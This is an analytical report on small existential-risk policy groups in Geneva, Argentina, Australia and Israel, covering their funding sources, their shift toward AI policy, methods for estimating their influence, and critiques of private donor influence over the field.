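The clearest experimental evidence concerns the public. Schubert, Caviola and Faber asked people to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that nearly causes it, much as Parfit had done. According to Shulman and Thornley's summary, only 23% judged extinction uniquely bad. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than it is today.

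The results suggest that many people can quickly adopt the longtermist view, but they don't show that the effect lasts or that anyone would pay higher taxes because of it. The assumption that persuaded the most people is also hard to use in Geneva, where officials told the Simon Institute that proposals for reducing existential risk sounded techno-utopian. Experts are sensitive to wording too. In one survey of AI researchers, small changes to the questions produced implausibly large changes in the answers, which is a reason to be careful with their forecasts as well.

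The evidence about officials comes mostly from people who were trying to persuade them. Their reports are useful because they include disappointments, such as the Spanish officials' impatience. But an official who dislikes a proposal may blame the wording out of politeness, and one who likes it might have liked it however it was worded. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance planned studies in 2022 to test its messages on different audiences, but it is unclear whether it ran them. A convincing test would send officials the same proposal with randomly assigned reasons for supporting it, and count how many agreed to a meeting or took some other step.

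### Local politics or the founders' own habits?

The founders' careers predict their methods about as well as the local settings do. Stauffer worked at the Geneva Science-Policy Interface, which brings researchers and international organizations together, and the Simon Institute set out to do much the same. Sadler advised a Home Affairs Minister and later wrote submissions to that minister's former department. Because the founders mostly stayed where they already had contacts, it is hard to separate the effects of place and person.

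ORCG helps to separate the influence of the audience from that of the founders' beliefs, because the same small team wrote for several audiences in one year. Torres and colleagues list three of the Simon Institute's responses to UN policy briefs as collaborations, including the response on future generations. In 2023 ORCG contributed to that text for the UN, a chapter about food for Argentina and clauses about computing power for EU negotiators. The founders and their beliefs were the same in each case, so the audience must explain much of the difference. But the subjects also differed, and ORCG's part in the UN texts may have been small.

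Funders also seem to have reinforced the Simon Institute's caution in Geneva. Its founders, Stauffer and Seifert, had already announced a low-profile approach and said they wanted funders who valued prudence. The institute's early funders then worried that it had little record of engaging with policymakers without causing harm, and one of them paid for only a minimal version of the organization. The institute agreed to limit its other fundraising until March 2022.

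### Why did so many groups turn to AI?

Local politics alone can't explain why groups in Switzerland, Australia and Israel moved in the same direction. The three countries have different political systems, and none of those systems changed enough in 2023 to account for the shift. The founders' backgrounds hadn't changed either.

COVID-19 affected every country and should have drawn the groups towards pandemics. It did at first, when the Simon Institute designed its outbreak exercise and Good Ancestors compared the expected deaths from different disasters. The effect seems to have faded as other crises took priority, and officials who had spent years paying for one pandemic may not have wanted to hear about the next.

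Funding explains more than local politics does, especially for ORCG. In 2023 its main fundraising failed just as Argentina was inviting it to help with the disaster plan, and private donors kept it going. Support for AI work was easier to find. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work* and *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* each record a grant from the same large American foundation's programme on advanced AI. By November 2024, JorgeTorresC and colleagues were warning that a "funding boom for AI safety" might overshadow pandemics and food security.

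The shortage of money even led ORCG to present its other work, including a project on Brazilian harvests, as partly a response to AI. In its emergency appeal of April 2025, ORCG told donors that work on food and disease mattered more because AI progress could "undermine nuclear deterrence" and speed up the design of biological weapons.

The same small network supplies funding and arguments. Shulman and Thornley's working paper lists Shulman as an adviser to Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), and ALTER, which now works mainly on AI policy, lists the same foundation as a funder. The groups' agreement about AI is less impressive because they didn't reach it independently, though this has no bearing on whether the argument is correct.

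Politics and advances in AI, as well as donors, gave groups reasons to work on AI. ORCG wrote its report on Spain's AI sandbox while it was struggling to raise money, because the EU was about to finish its AI law and Spain was about to lead the negotiations. ChatGPT had made the technology familiar to ministers, and governments were asking for advice. Australia opened its first consultation on AI safety in 2023, and the UN was planning a digital compact. A group looking for chances to influence policy would have found more of them in AI than in nuclear winter. AI was also becoming more capable, so people who had feared it for years had better reason to work on it.

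Local differences reappeared in the groups' work on AI. Digital Watch describes the Simon Institute's current work as "frontier AI diplomacy", but *International AI Governance with The Simon Institute*, written for an audience near Silicon Valley, says the institute works to "safely advance transformative AI". Good Ancestors tells Australian ministers that AI safety would build trust and help the economy, and ALTER drafts technical standards.

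Boyd and Wilson's project in New Zealand has kept working on food, fuel and isolation from trade, which are obvious worries for a remote country with about three weeks of diesel on shore.

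## Who funds these groups, and to whom do they answer?

Private donors connected to effective altruism pay for most of the known work of the Simon Institute, ORCG and Good Ancestors. Governments have added a few small contracts. Each group answers to its board and must follow charity rules, but no voters or large membership can replace its leaders. In practice, a handful of mostly American grantmakers decide how many staff each group can keep.

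### The Simon Institute's first year

The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance received about CHF 144,000 ($156,000) in its first twelve months. It says it sent six proposals worth about $600,000 to EA Funds, which pools donations from effective altruists for committees of grantmakers to distribute. It received $46,000, about 8% of the amount requested. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the technology investor Jaan Tallinn, rejected another application without comment. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on their giving, found the institute promising but too new to recommend.

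Private donors gave about CHF 68,000. The Swiss government's international law division agreed to pay CHF 50,000 for a project on governing existential risk, and the Geneva Science-Policy Interface promised CHF 30,000 for the pandemic exercise. With the EA Funds grant, these sums total about CHF 190,000. This is more than the institute said it had received, probably because some of the money had not yet arrived.

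The Swiss contract was the best sign that somebody outside the movement valued the work. However, the government already had contact with the institute's board members and proposed the collaboration through them. One of them, Igor Linkov, led the project.

Seifert was the only full-time employee, and the institute could guarantee his salary only until June 2022. Stauffer lived on a salary from the University of Geneva and worked the equivalent of 1.4 full-time jobs.

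### Why did funders fear clumsy advocacy?

A bad meeting with an ambassador can do more damage than a bad research paper, which usually goes unread. The ambassador may dismiss the whole subject and refuse to see the next group that raises it. The institute acknowledged that this could happen and listed several ways it might do harm, such as confusing officials about key ideas, putting off allies, mishandling a public crisis, or taking up so much space that better groups never started.

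Grantmakers also found an organization harder to evaluate than two individuals, and thought it would be harder to shut down if it failed. This was a problem for the founders, because diplomats take an organization more seriously than individuals. The EA Infrastructure Fund, part of EA Funds, paid for only a minimal version of the institute, and the limit on other fundraising ruled out any grant above CHF 100,000 until March 2022. Funders who had paid very little therefore had a good deal of control over how fast the institute could grow.

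The institute replied that longtermists with experience of international policy didn't consider its work particularly risky, and that the worry came mostly from people who knew less about the UN. It also relied on outside experts for policy ideas. It added that underfunding was itself a risk, because two overworked people couldn't manage a crisis.

The last point is fair, though an organization asking for money has an interest in making it. The others are hard to check. There is no sign that the institute did any damage, but some kinds of damage would leave no record, such as an official who stops answering emails.

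### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

In early 2022 the founders applied to the FTX Future Fund, a much richer funder that Sam Bankman-Fried financed from his cryptocurrency business. It aimed to spend between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year. By July 2022 the institute had $820,000 from the Future Fund and over $380,000 from SFF, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's profile of it. SFF had turned the institute down not long before. The combined amount was nearly eight times the institute's first-year income.

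By June 2022, FTX's Future Fund had spent $132 million on 262 grants and investments. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. The fund's staff resigned the same day and said it would probably not honour its commitments, the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, so even groups that had received their money had reason to worry that FTX's creditors would want it back.

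It is unclear how much of the $820,000 the Simon Institute received or kept. The institute survived and published two reports with the UN's disaster office the following year. Neither ORCG nor Good Ancestors is known to have received a Future Fund grant, but both were looking for donors after one of the largest had disappeared. ORCG started three months after the collapse, and its main fundraising failed that year. The collapse may have contributed to that failure, though nothing on record connects the two.

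### Money for AI

The largest known grants to all three groups come from Open Philanthropy, the foundation started by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy gave the Simon Institute $1,461,194 over two years for general support. Open Philanthropy's *Good Ancestors Policy* records two grants totalling $582,000 over two years for work on catastrophic risks in Australia. In both cases the money came from the foundation's programme on advanced AI, although neither grant's stated purpose mentions AI. Longterm Wiki's *Good Ancestors Policy* dates the Australian grants to December 2024 and lists another of $171,000 that year without showing who funded it.

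ORCG's grants were explicitly for AI. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records a grant of $110,000 for AI policy work in the EU and Latin America. Good Ventures' *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales* records another of $212,510 for AI Risk Explorer, a website on AI risk scenarios for policymakers and researchers. Longview Philanthropy supported ORCG's work on the EU's code of practice for AI, according to ORCG's review of 2024.

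| Group | Funder | Known amount | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute | EA Funds | $46,000 | First year |
| Simon Institute | Swiss government | CHF 50,000 | First year |
| Simon Institute | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | By July 2022 |
| Simon Institute | SFF | Over $380,000 | By July 2022 |
| Simon Institute | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 over two years | Unclear |
| ORCG | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | Unclear |
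| ORCG | Open Philanthropy | $212,510 over two years | October 2024 |
| ORCG | Longview Philanthropy | Unclear | 2024 |
| Good Ancestors | Open Philanthropy | $582,000 over two years | December 2024 |
| Good Ancestors | Astral Codex Ten | $65,000 | 2025 |
| Good Ancestors | UK AI Security Institute | Unclear | About 2025 |

SFF also favors AI. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) sorted the 89 organizations SFF recommended that year by subject and found that 86% of about $34 million went to AI and 7% to biosecurity. This preference predates the FTX collapse. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) counted $196 million in Open Philanthropy grants on AI risks by December 2021, against $99 million for biosecurity and pandemics and $37 million for global catastrophic risks.

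The effect on ORCG was severe. In late 2024 JorgeTorresC and colleagues listed six projects outside AI, including a study of how Mexican hospitals had responded to COVID-19 and a handbook for governments on emerging risks. The cheapest versions of all six would have cost $280,000, less than Open Philanthropy's two AI grants to the group. ORCG had spent two years building up demand for its work among Latin American ministries, but that demand did not bring in money for salaries. By April 2025 ORCG wanted to know whether there was "enough demand from funders" to continue its work on food, disease and disaster planning.

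In its 2025 appeal, Good Ancestors said it didn't want more than half its funding to come from a single source. Open Philanthropy's grants to the group average $291,000 a year, so to stay within that limit it would have to raise at least as much elsewhere. *Greg Sadler*, a Scene Wiki page, records $65,000 from Astral Codex Ten, which covers less than a quarter of that amount. The limit also helps with fundraising, since the group could tell small donors that each dollar they gave would "unlock" more from large ones.

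The Australian accounts are harder to interpret. According to CivicGraph, Good Ancestors Policy took in A$695,000 in 2023 and spent only A$146,000. Donations made up A$27,000 of its income, so most of the rest was probably grants. The Good Ancestors Project took in about A$1.3 million and spent all of it. CivicGraph lists it as serving "other charities", so it may mainly have passed money on, and adding the two incomes could count some money twice. A Manifund grantmaker gave the group the last $5,000 in their budget but thought it "reasonably likely" to close anyway.

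### How can anyone estimate influence?

The results of lobbying are harder to measure than the number of bed nets a funder has paid for. When Astral Codex Ten reviewed its first grants, it gave a project on a new deworming drug 10/10 and the Australian lobbying "?/10". When it later announced a grant to Sadler, it credited the earlier Australian team with "significant victories" on pandemic preparedness, charity tax and AI safety, according to the text on Manifund. The announcement doesn't explain why the assessment changed.

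The cheapest method is for a group to judge its own counterfactual influence, as the Simon Institute did for its first year. But its staff have a stake in the answer and have to imagine what would have happened without the group's work.

Tracing documents gives firmer evidence. An evaluator collects dated drafts, finds the version in which a proposal first appears, and checks whether anyone else had asked for the same thing. This method suits ORCG's work in Argentina, because ORCG (2023) names the commission that put ORCG's chapter in a working manual. An evaluator could compare the manual with the disaster plan the government approved in 2026 to see how much of the chapter remained.

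Interviews can reveal influence that doesn't show up in a text. They work best if the interviewer asks officials what changed their minds before naming the group, and also talks to officials who rejected its advice. Good Ancestors says the Australian government has used its briefs in internal decisions, and that government reviews have made specific recommendations it asked for. It also says it can't make all its evidence public. There are good reasons to protect an adviser who helped, but Australian voters, unlike donors, can't ask to see the evidence in confidence.

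The last problem is dividing the credit. If two organizations were both essential to a result, each can truthfully say that it would not have happened without them, and a funder who adds up their claims will count the result twice. The Shapley value, from game theory, avoids this by crediting each partner with the average amount it adds on joining, across every order in which the partners could have joined. The shares then add up to exactly the value of the result.

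### What was the dinner worth?

The Simon Institute's biosecurity dinner of November 2021 is a good test because one grantmaker valued it at about $50,000, seven or eight times the $6,000 to $7,000 it cost. If that estimate is right, and the only partners were the institute and the Oxford biosecurity researchers who came to Geneva, the institute's share of that value depends on what the researchers could have arranged by themselves.

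| What the researchers could have arranged alone | Value the institute added | Institute's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing useful | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| A meeting worth $20,000 | $30,000 | $15,000 |
| A meeting worth $45,000 | $5,000 | $2,500 |

In the last case, the dinner cost more than the institute added. The institute said only that the researchers would otherwise have been "less likely" to get such a close look at diplomacy and "unlikely" to meet key people in a setting where they could talk freely. A reader who commented on its review asked how much less likely, and was unsure of the institute's counterfactual value and Shapley value because it had worked mostly through collaborations. The reader still thought a grant made sense as a gamble on a rare large success.

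The $50,000 is also a weak starting point. It is one sympathetic person's answer to a hypothetical question, and that person didn't have to pay. It values access rather than any reduction in the risk of a pandemic, since the benefits the institute described were mainly contacts and inside information for researchers. It leaves out what the researchers spent on travel and the diplomats' time. The institute chose to describe this dinner out of 18 events, presumably because it went well, so the figure can't be applied to the other 17. Even if the dinner was worth the full $50,000, that is less than a third of the institute's income that year.

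### A small field with private money

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp worked in the field when they criticized it. Cremer was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose researchers attended the dinner, and Kemp was at CSER, which Tallinn had co-founded.

Cremer and Kemp argue that the most influential approach to existential risk rests on three unusual beliefs: that it would be good to explore forms of life beyond the human, that more happy lives are always better, and that the far future often matters most when we choose what to do. Few people hold all three. In one survey, fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which the second belief belongs. Without claiming that this makes the beliefs false, Cremer and Kemp say it is dangerous to rely on one minority view when thoughtful people disagree about ethics, because that view affects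 which risks researchers study and which remedies they recommend.

Cremer and Kemp use AI as an example. In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord ranked it as the biggest existential risk of the coming century but recommended research on making advanced AI safe, though others might have wanted to delay or stop it. Billionaires and millionaires fund much of existential risk research and often sit on its advisory boards, so Cremer and Kemp fear that a tiny, wealthy minority will gain privileged influence over dangers that everybody shares. They want a more diverse field and public deliberation on the policies it proposes.

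One reply is that governments, not these advisers, make the decisions. Cremer and Kemp answer that the advisers are deliberately gaining influence, and point out that the term "existential risks" had already appeared in a report by the UN Secretary-General. That is true, but getting a term into a report takes far less influence than controlling what states do.

A better reply is that most of the proposals don't depend on the unusual beliefs, as Shulman and Thornley's cost-benefit case suggests. This answers the objection to individual proposals but not the one about priorities, because a donor's beliefs can still determine whether an official hears about food or AI.

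Without private donors, these subjects would have few advocates, because future people can't donate and the likely victims of a rare disaster don't know who they are. AI companies, by contrast, can easily afford lobbyists. That is a good reason to allow private funding, but not to leave it undisclosed. The complaint about AI is also out of date. Good Ancestors has proposed a treaty that could cap what AI systems are capable of, which a movement devoted to building them as fast as possible would be unlikely to support.

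### Do local groups make the problem smaller?

These groups bring in people from outside Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, where Cremer and Kemp found that most of the field was based. Some also look for allies who have never heard of longtermism. Good Ancestors says it has worked with unions, church groups, animal advocates and young people. Such allies can refuse to sign a group's letter, which gives them a little power over what the group asks for.

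But the same people appear repeatedly in this network. Sadler sits on the boards or advisory boards of ALLFED, the food research group that worked with ORCG, and of Effective Altruism Australia. The Manifund grantmaker disclosed that a colleague and friend, Chelsea Liang, had worked at Good Ancestors and supplied information about it, and that Sadler had advised on one of the grantmaker's projects. Open Philanthropy's *Chelsea Liang* records A$46,140 for Liang's biosecurity work at Good Ancestors. In Israel, ALTER (2025) was looking for donations that SFF would match. A favourable assessment from inside the network is therefore weaker evidence than one from an outsider, though none of these ties is improper.

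The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, paid for some of Good Ancestors' research on new AI risks while the group was urging Australia to set up a similar institute. The group was already asking for one in 2024, so the British money probably doesn't explain the request, but an Australian minister would want to know about the funding.

A local group reduces the problem most when it can change what donors fund. ORCG tried to do this by telling its donors that Latin America needed work on food, disease and disaster planning. It had evidence of official interest from Argentina, but the donors funded AI work instead. Good Ancestors' limit on funding from any single donor is a better protection, if it can keep to it, because a group with several donors can disappoint one without losing all its funding. None of the three groups is known to have asked a panel of ordinary citizens which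 catastrophes it should work on.
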